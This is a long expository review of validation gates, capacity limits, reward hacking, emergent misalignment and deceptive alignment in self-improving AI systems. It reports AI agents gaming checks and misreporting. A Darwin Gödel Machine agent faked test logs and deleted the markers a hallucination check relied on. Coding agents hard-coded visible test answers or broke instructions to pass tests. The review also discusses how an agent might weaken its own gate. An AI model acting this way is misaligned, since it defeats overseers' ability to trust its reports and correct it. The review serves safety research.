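### What the cap still adds

In this example, the cap adds nothing to the validation test when the learner sees only the test's verdicts. The refined count keeps the margin at about 0.07 even for a million rounds, which is below the 0.10 that the cap provides.

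The cap becomes useful when the learner sees more than whether each change was accepted. If the gate reports exact scores, there are 10,001 possible answers per round instead of two, and counting histories gives a margin of about 0.21 after 100 rounds. If the learner can read the validation cases and their answers, counting histories gives no useful guarantee. The cap's margin stays at 0.10 in both situations because it holds for every rule in the family, however the learner found it. This matters for systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a model reads the logs of failed benchmark tasks to propose the next change.

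The cap must be small to provide this protection. If a coding agent can write a patch of 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits, the margin that covers all possible patches with 10,000 validation cases is 0.53. A change would then have to lower the error by more than 1, which is impossible. For agents that write code, hiding the held-out results therefore gives much more protection than capping capacity. A cap may still help if the overseer has plenty of training data but few validation cases, since it also limits the gap between training error and true risk.

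Both approaches fail if the learner's language model has already trained on the validation cases.

### Betting on each change

The margins so far protect against the worst possible source, and they treat the old and new errors as if they varied separately. A sharper test runs both versions on the same cases. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, builds a gate from such comparisons. It ignores every case that both versions get right or both get wrong, and treats the rest as bets:

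1. The gate starts with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. When only the new version is right, the stake grows by half. When only the old version is right, the stake halves.
3. The gate accepts the change as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the cases run out first, it rejects the change.

If the new version is no better than the old one, each bet is fair or unfavourable, so the stake cannot grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. This bound holds no matter when the gate stops, so the gate can end a test early if the evidence is clear. Eight wins in a row, or ten wins with one loss, are enough to accept a change.

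The test often misses small improvements. With these bets, the stake tends to shrink unless the new version wins more than about 63% of the cases on which the two differ. A version that wins 60% of them is a real improvement, but the gate will usually reject it even with unlimited cases. Smaller bets would eventually detect it but would need more cases.

ZayxShawn tested the gate, PACE, on small Qwen2.5 language models whose prompts another model edited. The tests used 40 problems for the gate and 120 fresh ones to check its decisions, and compared PACE with a greedy rule that accepts any change that raises the score. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large improvement. On school mathematics problems, the greedy rule accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on the fresh problems. PACE accepted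 only the removal of the harmful instruction. With the largest model, PACE raised accuracy by an average of 74 percentage points and the greedy rule by 54, and the greedy rule's results varied much more across the five runs. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of cases did just as well as PACE.

In another experiment, the models sampled their answers at random and no large improvement was available. The greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% brought no improvement, and the smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run. These experiments show that a greedy rule accepts changes based on noise when it has only 40 cases. They cover only prompt edits on small models from 2024, so they are weaker evidence about agents that rewrite their code.

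The guarantee has two gaps. It applies to each candidate separately, so a run with 200 useless candidates could accept up to ten of them on average. It also assumes that the bets are fair for a useless candidate, which may be false if the learner used the same cases to write it. For example, an agent that put the answers to the 40 problems in its prompt would win every bet, and the gate would accept the change if the old version had failed at least eight problems. ZayxShawn treats such reuse as a matter for experiments and does not claim a proof.

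### An error budget for the whole run

A stricter gate limits the chance of even one mistake during the learner's lifetime. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with a statistical test, and divides a fixed error budget among all the tests. With a total budget of 0.05, test number k can receive 0.05 / (k × (k + 1)), which allows the first test a 2.5% chance of error and the tenth about 0.045%. However many tests there are, these allowances total at most 5%, so the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is also at most 5%.

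The learner may use development data to find and screen candidates. Once the learner chooses one, the gate freezes it and tests it on new random draws. Every test counts against the allowance, even if it fails or is interrupted. Otherwise, the learner could keep restarting a test until it passed.

Wu and colleagues tried this on a small numerical problem in which they could calculate the true effect of every change. In 76.5% of 2,000 runs, a quick screening test on eight cases accepted at least one change that brought no improvement. The full gate accepted no such changes and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but used about nine times as many evaluations. A gate that allowed each test a 5% chance of error, with no lifetime error budget, also accepted no such changes, used fewer evaluations than the full gate and ended with an almost identical success rate. In this experiment,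 the benefit came from careful testing rather than the lifetime budget.

In a second set of simulations, the lifetime budget did reduce the share of runs with a mistake, to between 0.15% and 0.20%, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% when each test had its own 5% allowance. However, at least 98.7% of this reduction came from runs whose only mistakes were changes with no effect, which do little damage. The budgeted gate also ended with lower performance and higher costs in all four settings, because its later tests were too strict to detect modest improvements. For one such improvement, the chance of acceptance fell from 29% at a 5% allowance to 4.6% at the tenth test's allowance.

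The gate has also controlled a real training run, though a very short one. An image classifier trained on 100 categories proposed two changes to itself, each consisting of further training at a different learning rate. On 25,000 random draws from a confirmation set, the first proposal was right where its parent was wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times, so the gate accepted it. The second had gained 0.43 percentage points on the development images, but the corresponding counts on the confirmation draws were 401 and 405, so the gate rejected it. On separate images, the first change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the second would have added only 0.04 points. Both decisions were sensible, but two decisions cannot show how often the gate would be wrong over a long run.

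A lifetime error budget also conflicts with open-ended learning. Wu and colleagues prove that a learner with such a budget will accept only finitely many changes if the strength of evidence from any one test has a fixed limit. As the error allowed for each test shrinks, accepting a change eventually requires stronger evidence than a test can provide. The learner can avoid this by collecting more evidence for later tests, just as a rising capacity cap requires more and more data.

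### Limiting the share of bad changes

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents a gate, TRUST, that controls the proportion of bad changes among those accepted, rather than the chance of accepting any bad change. TRUST also tolerates small losses. In the main experiments, the target is that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted changes lower the true score by 10 percentage points or more.

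Limiting the share of accepted changes that are mistakes lets later tests be less strict, because each accepted change makes one further mistake a smaller share of the total. With an error budget of 0.30 spread evenly over 30 rounds, the first test has an allowance of 1%. After five accepted changes, the same 0.01 portion of the budget gives the next test an allowance of 6%. A language model can shift the budget towards promising candidates, but the guarantee does not depend on how well it chooses them.

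TRUST also requires more evidence from validation cases that the gate has used before. The proof assumes that this correction is large enough. At the setting used in the main experiments, this means assuming that a change that truly lowers the score by 10 points will appear to lower it by at least 8 points, on average, on reused cases. Nobody can check this directly, and Gao and colleagues give no way to calculate the right correction from data. An agent that saved the validation answers would violate the assumption.

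They compared TRUST with other gates on question answering, reading comprehension and programming, using two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. Each run lasted 30 rounds, with 200 validation examples and 300 separate test examples. The table averages results over the six combinations of task and model, with five runs of each. The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine use different formulas for the strength of the evidence.

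| Gate | Final gain in percentage points | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Improving candidates that the gate accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% |

The greedy rule made far more mistakes than TRUST, yet its average final gain was only 1.2 points lower. It beat TRUST in two of the six settings, gaining 36.2 points against 31.5 on reading comprehension with DeepSeek and 28.0 against 26.5 on programming with Qwen. It accepted about half of the improving candidates, while TRUST accepted about one in seven, and these extra improvements made up for much of the harm from its mistakes. With five runs per setting, the difference in average gain is too small to establish that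 TRUST produces better agents.

The careful gates did make progress much steadier. The largest fall in true score during a run averaged 5.0 points under the greedy rule and 0.05 under TRUST. Steadiness matters if people use the agent while it is improving, or if one bad version could do lasting damage. If someone will test the final agent thoroughly and can discard it, a greedy search may be good enough.

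The strictest gates accepted almost no changes. The Bernstein version accepted none, and the Hoeffding version accepted three across all 30 runs. A gate can easily satisfy a lifetime guarantee by refusing every change, so an overseer should count the improvements it accepts as well as the mistakes it avoids. PACE made even fewer mistakes than TRUST, although it has no guarantee for the whole run.

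None of these gates limits capacity, so the results suggest that careful held-out testing can prevent most bad changes over a few dozen rounds without a cap. The experiments do not include agents that actively try to pass the gate, and a longer run would reuse the same 200 examples more often.

### Agents that save memories without a test

Many agents don't test self-modifications before accepting them. After each task, a memory-based agent writes down the lessons it inferred, then uses those notes on later tasks. Each note is a self-modification that takes effect immediately. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated two such methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, on web-browsing tasks. They ran each experiment three times and shuffled the order of the tasks.

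When the 812 tasks of a benchmark were given in their usual order, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. When the tasks were shuffled, it scored an average of 4.5 percentage points lower than an agent with no memory. The usual order begins with easier tasks, which apparently lets the agent save useful notes first, but real users would not put their easier requests first.

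Memory also made results vary more between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons, and in one group of 48 tasks the best and worst runs differed by more than 10 points. A chance success early in a run can produce a bad note that the agent keeps using. In one case, a map website failed to load, so the agent estimated a travel distance with a formula for the shortest path over the Earth's surface. The estimate happened to be accepted as correct, and the agent saved the method and used it on later tasks instead of the website's route planner.

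Ye and colleagues gave the agent the true result of each task, so these failures did not come from another model's grading mistakes, although the benchmark's own checks occasionally contained errors. Giving the memory system more information about the tasks and the environment recovered 31% of the lost performance. Ye and colleagues conclude that unchecked memories are hypotheses rather than lessons, and call for ways to validate them.

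A gate could test each new note on held-out tasks, but the results suggest this would be difficult. On one group of 180 tasks, the score of the agent without memory varied by 4.4 points between identical runs, so a gate that compared single runs could easily accept a note that didn't help. A note's value may also depend on which other notes the agent has saved. An overseer could test notes in batches, with several runs and different task orders, though this would slow learning and cost more.

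Self-modification does not always lead to overfitting, however. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), an agent's revisions to its own scaffold raised its scores on held-out tasks in all six settings, by 2.75 to 6.41 percentage points. In five settings, the gain was larger on the held-out tasks than on the tasks used to make the revisions.

Even a real gain on held-out tasks may not carry over to different ones. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) studied agents that learned from experience at chess, Go and Hex. Improvements on new games of the same kind often transferred only partly to games against stronger opponents. A validation gate tests whether a change helps on cases like those in the validation set, so an agent that moves on to harder problems needs new validation cases.

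### Protecting the gate

All these guarantees assume that the learner cannot change the gate. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent may have a reason to weaken the gate, because it blocks changes that would raise the agent's utility. Even an agent that is not hostile to oversight could look for ways to improve faster and correctly identify the gate as the obstacle.

The protection has to cover more than the acceptance rule. Wu and colleagues place the evaluation program, access to the confirmation data, the statistical test and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that candidate changes cannot bypass or rewrite. Otherwise, the learner could read the confirmation data and save the answers, or reset the record and give every test the larger error allowance meant for the first.

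The two-part rule is not a safe test of changes to itself. A lower threshold doesn't change the learner's current answers, so if proposed alone it would show no gain and the rule would reject it. But if the learner combined the lower threshold with a useful edit, the rule would measure only the gain from the edit and could accept both. An overseer therefore has to separate changes to the rule from all other changes and judge them differently.

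If a second gate decides which changes to the first are acceptable, something must also protect the second gate, and so on. Wang and colleagues list three options: make the gate impossible to change, have something outside the learner enforce it, or require every change to the gate to preserve the same limit on the reachable family. They do not claim to solve this regress. The last option still needs a trustworthy check that the limit holds, and that the learner cannot edit.

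A change to the gate is safe without a new statistical argument if the new gate accepts only modifications that the old one would also have accepted, because the original proof still covers them. A designer could therefore let the learner lower its cap or raise its threshold, but never reverse either change. A simple, fixed program could enforce this by comparing the old and new values. However, the gate could become so strict that learning stops, and only a person could then relax it.

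In practice, the regress has to end at something the learner cannot modify, such as a separate computer that holds the validation data and reports only whether each modification passed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, only the boundaries of the software the agents ran in kept them from editing the selection rules. The statistical guarantee is only as reliable as those boundaries, and the theorems about gates cannot prove that the boundaries will hold.

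## Judging whether a capacity limit makes behaviour safer

A capacity limit, like a validation gate, is only as good as the tests used with it. The error bounds in the earlier sections apply to the chosen measure of loss, on cases from the same source as the sample. Safety depends on whether the system does what people wanted, including in situations that nobody tested.

### The measured score and the intended goal

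Suppose a company wants a filter that publishes only correct answers, and trains it on the decisions of human raters. The filter's only input is how confident each answer sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The raters approve every answer that scores above 0.6. The filter applies a single threshold to this score, so its hypothesis class has VC dimension 1. After training on 1,000 rated answers, its error rate in predicting the raters' decisions on new answers is almost certainly below 1%. But if half of all answers are wrong and confidence is unrelated to correctness, half of the answers the filter publishes will be wrong.

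The filter's error on the intended goal has three parts:

intended error = measured error + generalization gap + specification gap

The specification gap is the true risk under the intended goal minus the true risk under the goal that the raters' decisions represent. In this example, the measured error and the generalization gap are close to zero, but the specification gap is about 0.5. A capacity limit restricts only the generalization gap. A richer filter that could read the answers would not fix the problem either, because training would still reward it for matching the raters.

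A bound on average error also doesn't specify which errors the system makes. If the loss counts every error as 1, deleting a customer's database adds no more to the loss than a spelling mistake. A program that does something disastrous in one case in 10,000 has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests, whatever its capacity.

A limit is more useful when people can measure the harm they care about. If auditors checked whether a random sample of the published answers was correct, they would quickly find the problem. If a learner then trained on that sample, a small capacity would make it less likely to pass by luck. A capacity limit can therefore make a good safety test more trustworthy.

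### Larger models and flawed rewards

Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of whether larger agents do this more. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They trained agents on the flawed rewards and scored them on the intended ones, while varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, the intended reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those it fell abruptly at a certain size.

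An agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway. Its designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. The agent learned to merge when its network was smaller, but with a larger network it stopped its cars on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised average speed, but it also raised average journey time. Capping the network just below the size at which this behaviour appeared would have prevented it, but there was little warning of what that size was.

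Larger networks did no such harm in the Atari game Riverraid, where the flawed reward was for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. They flew more skilfully and scored more points. Pan and colleagues also found that longer training, finer control over actions and better observations could each lower the intended reward in some environments, and a cap on parameters would not have restricted any of these.

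These agents were small and learned from scratch. In some recent experiments on large pretrained models, size had the opposite effect. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models, which read both images and text, to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the answer and gave too much credit for refusing. After training with this reward, a stronger model judged 42.6% of the 2-billion-parameter model's answers to be reward hacking, compared with 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion.

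The largest model's answers were still worse than the starting model's in 54.9% of comparisons. A better reward, which also checked for keywords from a reference answer, reduced hacking to 25.5% for the smallest model and 11.9% for the largest. The smallest model's answers improved on average with this reward, while the largest model's got worse with the poorer one. Improving the reward therefore did more for average quality than making the model sixteen times larger.

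The benefit of size also depended on the training method. Yao and colleagues ran a stress test that rewarded one exact refusal phrase and penalized everything else. From 2 billion to 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate stayed between 67% and 68% with a training method called RLOO but fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with another called DAPO.

Coding agents show a similar mixture. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents write whole programs, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. They can see tests of individual features but not tests that combine them. Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but models with lower scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did worse on the hidden ones. Among the runs with the largest gaps between visible and hidden test scores, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program length.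 One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but a weak agent can fail to make features work together without gaming anything. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates cheating from inability more clearly. It changes the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by breaking the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of these tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than the older, less capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

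How often the same models cheated depended heavily on the set-up. On one set of shorter problems, stricter instructions to stop and report flawed tests cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but it also made agents worse at ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and kept most of the legitimate performance, but an agent could still write code that recognized a test and returned the expected answer.

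Larger reward models, which score answers during training, are also not reliably harder to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) reports tests of whether eight reward models, with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters, preferred a good answer to one written to exploit the scoring. Average success ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, and the model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several much smaller ones.

A plausible explanation for the mixed results is that greater ability makes both the intended task and the loophole easier. A stronger model has more ways to exploit a loophole that takes skill, such as tampering with a test suite. But always refusing takes no skill, so when that is the loophole, a stronger model gains more from learning to do the task properly. Someone who sets a capacity limit would need to know whether exploiting the reward's loophole takes skill.

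### Misalignment that spreads from narrow training

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that a model shows on unrelated subjects after training on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), after training GPT-4o to write insecure code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on 12 open models. They used two random seeds and compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code.

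| Model | Parameters | Seeds on which misalignment spread |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | Both |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | Both |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | One |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | One |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | One |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | Neither |

The correlation between model size and the strength of the misalignment effect was 0.67. This is the clearest recent evidence that a larger model can be more vulnerable, though only two models showed the effect consistently. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided the misalignment, and the model had already learned at least 90% of the task by then.

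Small models can show the effect too. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, produced the effect in a model with 14 billion parameters by training the model on risky financial advice. A single rank-1 adapter was enough. For a matrix with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, this adapter has only 10,000 trainable weights. A cap on how much of a model may change would have to be extremely low to exclude such an update, and would then exclude most useful updates too.

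The training data may explain why some small models are vulnerable. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. Models gave more harmful answers to closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Presenting the same content in a different format, such as rewriting medical advice as code, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Financial advice resembles ordinary questions more than insecure code does, which could be why it affected a model much smaller than those that insecure code consistently affected.

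Comparisons by size also depend on what researchers count as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours they showed. A larger model could therefore be more deceptive and less abusive than a smaller one with the same overall rate.

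### Do larger models fail more consistently?

An AI system that consistently pursues a wrong goal poses a different danger from one that makes scattered mistakes. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how the balance between the two changes with model size. They asked models the same questions many times and divided the errors into bias, which is high when a model always picks the same wrong answer, and variance, which is high when it picks a different answer each time. They defined incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance.

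For Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, errors on easy questions became more coherent with size. On the hardest questions, coherence stayed level or fell, although this trend was noisy. Reasoning length had a clearer effect than model size. Across models and tasks, errors were less coherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that minimizes a simple function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance.

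Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model makes fewer erratic errors. If bias contributes 8 units of error and variance contributes 2, incoherence is 20%. If a larger model reduces both to 1, incoherence rises to 50%, even though error from variance has halved. The results therefore do not support capping a model's size to make its behaviour more predictable.

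The results also do not show that larger models would be safe when their objective is wrong. Hägele and colleagues measured bias relative to known correct answers, in tasks whose objectives they believe were well specified. They warn that if an objective is flawed, those flaws could cause most of the remaining error as models get better at everything else. The filter in the earlier example would be perfectly coherent, since it would publish the same confident falsehoods every time.

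### How the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed a check

In experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying system defeated a safety check. Zhang, Hu and colleagues noticed that an agent sometimes falsely reported running tests and wrote fake logs of the results. They asked the system to reduce these hallucinations. Their check detected false reports using markers that the agent's code added to the logs when it used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the check could no longer detect false reports.

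No reasonable capacity cap would have prevented this edit. Removing code makes a program shorter, so a limit on code length would have allowed it and a penalty on length would have rewarded it. A limit on patch size would not have helped either, because deleting a 50-character line takes at most about 400 bits to describe, and a real repair would probably take more. A cap strict enough to forbid such small edits would forbid almost all self-improvement.

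A validation gate that used the same check would also have accepted the edit. With the markers gone, the agent would score well on held-out cases for the same reason it did on the original ones, so the trick generalizes and is not a case of overfitting.

Restricting where the agent could make edits would have worked better than restricting how much it could edit. If a protected program had recorded every use of a tool, the agent could not have removed the evidence. People could still find the problem afterwards because the researchers had kept a record of each change. One incident does not show how often this happens, and none of the experiments described here varies the cap on a self-modifying agent and measures misbehaviour. Researchers could do this by giving copies of one agent different edit limits and the same flawed check, then comparing their behaviour using a second check that the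 agents never see.

### Does simplicity favour good goals?

Training tends to find simple solutions, as the success of very large networks suggests, but whether this tendency leads to good goals is disputed. Evan Hubinger argued in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) that it could favour deceptive systems, which have goals of their own and behave well during training so that nobody changes those goals. Human values are complicated, so a system that pursued them directly would need a complicated goal. A deceptive system could have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, and work out that it should behave well for now. If training favours simple goals, it may therefore favour deceptive systems.

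Joe Carlsmith examined this argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023) and thought the advantage in simplicity was probably small. A capable model already has to represent human values to understand people, so giving it those values as a goal may only require pointing to that representation. Picking out one concept from a million takes about 20 bits, whether the concept is honesty or the number of paperclips. Even if simpler concepts had somewhat shorter labels, the difference would be tiny in a model with billions of weights. A deceptive system also has to do extra reasoning about when to behave well. Carlsmith still put the chance of such scheming at about 25% for advanced, goal-directed systems trained with standard methods, partly because many different goals could motivate it.

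Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized this argument from the number of possible goals in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). By the same reasoning, they wrote, neural networks should always overfit, because the great majority of rules that fit the training data fail on new data. Since networks do generalize, counting the possibilities is a poor guide to what training will find. They also rejected the assumption that a network has a separate slot for its goal, which training fills with the simplest option. If a goal is only a pattern in behaviour, a short English description of it is little evidence that a network could learn it easily.

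Their reply works against a simple count of goals. Hubinger answered that we should count the settings of a network's weights, not the rules those settings produce. Madhow and Wang's explanation of good generalization relies on a similar count. The success of image classifiers does not settle the matter, because a deceptive system would also do well on new cases that resembled its training. The disagreement is mainly about how networks represent goals, which a theorem about capacity cannot resolve.

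Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more definite result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They asked whether a machine could work out what a person wants by finding the simplest explanation of the person's behaviour. Each explanation combines a set of preferences with a planner, which turns preferences into actions and may make mistakes. Consider someone who eats cake every evening but would rather be healthy:

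1. Let L be the length of the shortest program that reproduces the person's behaviour. Any full explanation can also reproduce it, so no explanation can be much shorter than L.
2. One explanation is that the person has no preferences and just follows the program. Its length is L plus a small constant.
3. Another is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what the program dictates, cake included. Its length is also L plus a small constant.
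4. A third is that the person always chooses the worst option by their own standards, and wants the opposite of what they do. Again, its length is L plus a small constant.

All these explanations are about as simple as possible, and all fit the behaviour perfectly. The true explanation, which separates the wish to be healthy from the weakness for cake, is probably longer because it contains more information. Observing more behaviour would not help distinguish them, since they all predict the same actions.

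A limit on description length therefore cannot by itself make a learner find what people want, and a strict limit might exclude the true account. The proof does not rule out learning preferences with additional assumptions, such as that people are usually sincere when they say they regret something. People would have to choose those assumptions for reasons other than simplicity.

### Would a limit make a system easier to verify?

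Another argument for a limit is that people could check a less expressive system more thoroughly. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents theorems meant to show that nobody can verify the safety of highly expressive systems. Yao's proposed options are to limit expressive power to what people can verify, accept some unverifiable risk, or invent new methods.

Its main computational theorem concerns checking that a system never does anything unsafe. The proof turns a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables into a system that acts safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m combinations of values. One false case proves the system unsafe, but no known method can quickly rule out such a case for every formula. With 20 variables there are about a million combinations to try, and with 300 there are more than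 10^90.

This argument is sound for the worst case, but it does not support a cap on VC dimension. The class of all formulas up to 10,000 bits long has VC dimension at most 10,000, yet many of those formulas may be impractical to check. A class containing just one formula has VC dimension 0, even if that formula is impractical to check. The class of all yes-or-no tables over a million inputs has VC dimension one million, but anyone can check a table by reading every entry. A limit meant to help verification has to restrict the system's structure or its number of inputs.

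The theorem is also less relevant to realistic error rates than the paper claims. It applies to permitted error rates below 1/2^m. Yao suggests that high-impact systems need an error rate of at most one in a billion, and places that rate in the intractable range. But one in a billion is below 1/2^m only if m is 29 or less. There are then at most 2^29 (about 537 million) inputs, which a computer can try one at a time.

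For larger systems, about 3 billion random tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about one in a billion. This could be very expensive, and the result would apply only to inputs from the same source as the test inputs. Yao makes the fair objection that a capable system, or someone attacking it, may search for the rare inputs that cause failure. Random testing gives little protection against such a search, but a proof covering every input would protect against it.

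According to another of the paper's theorems, the safe settings of a network's weights have zero volume, so training will almost never reach one. The proof is wrong. It uses a safety margin that changes continuously with the weights, and a network is safe if its margin is at least ε. A network with a margin of 2ε therefore stays safe under any sufficiently small change to its weights, so it lies inside a region of safe networks with positive volume. In the paper's simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met a looser standard of safety.

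The paper also calculates that, with m inputs, only one in 2^(2^m) possible behaviours is safe, or one in 65,536 with four inputs. This assumes that exactly one behaviour is acceptable, but most real tasks can be done acceptably in many ways.

Verification works for some small systems. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 hidden units. This supports a narrower use of limits, in which a designer could keep the component that approves dangerous actions small enough to verify and leave the rest of the learner unrestricted. People would still have to define danger precisely. They can do this for the distance between two aircraft, but Yao reasonably doubts that anyone could write a complete specification of "don't manipulate humans".

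### The cost of a limit that is too low

A limit can make behaviour less safe by excluding the right rule. Suppose a pump should run only when a pressure reading is between 0.4 and 0.6, and all readings from 0 to 1 are equally likely. A learner restricted to thresholds on a line cannot represent this rule. Its best option is never to run the pump, which is wrong 20% of the time. Intervals have VC dimension 2, compared with 1 for thresholds, and they include the correct rule. Capping the VC dimension at 1 would therefore give a tighter guarantee but a worse controller. A cap on memory can do similar damage, as in the earlier example of thresholds on whole numbers.

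In the experiments on image questions, the smallest model hacked the same flawed reward more than twice as often as the largest. A developer who chose the smallest model for safety would have made reward hacking worse.

Limiting how hard a system pursues its objective may be more useful than limiting what it can represent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent whose fixed objective scores outcomes, whatever actions led to them. They prove that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent avoids catastrophe only if its objective contains enough information about what the designer wants. The minimum number of bits is

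D / p

where p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any given outcome. D measures how far the required performance is above what an agent with an arbitrary objective would achieve.

For example, suppose the required performance is 0.5, the figure for an arbitrary objective is 0.01 after allowing for variation, and p is one in a million. D is then about 2.3 bits, and the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. Many photo files are larger than that, so the formula alone does not show that a safe objective is impractical. Marklund and colleagues argue that realistic requirements are far greater, because describing one safe outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes and the objective might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes. The basic theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information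 about the value of any other. A second version relaxes this assumption for groups of similar outcomes.

They also prove that a flawed objective can be useful if the agent pursues it gently enough. Their agent maximizes

λ × (expected score on the flawed objective) − (divergence from a default way of behaving)

When λ is close to zero, the agent barely departs from its default behaviour, which is harmless but achieves little. When λ is very large, the agent pursues the flawed objective regardless of the consequences. For any limit on the information in the objective, some combination of objective and λ gives a better result than an uninformed agent's best. This theorem requires that the default policies differ in how well they turn out, and it does not provide a way to find the right λ.

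Developers can apply this kind of restraint by penalizing departures from a pretrained model or by stopping training early. Early stopping usually prevented emergent misalignment in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments. Neither method changes which rules the network can represent.

A rule that allows only what people can verify would have a different drawback, because it would limit learners to work that people can check quickly and reliably. Cao and Yang observe that AI has made its fastest discoveries in fields where such checks exist, including mathematics, programming and simulation. A new drug, however, may take years of clinical trials to evaluate. An overseer who required proof of a system's value before letting it explore such a problem would prevent the work that could provide that proof.
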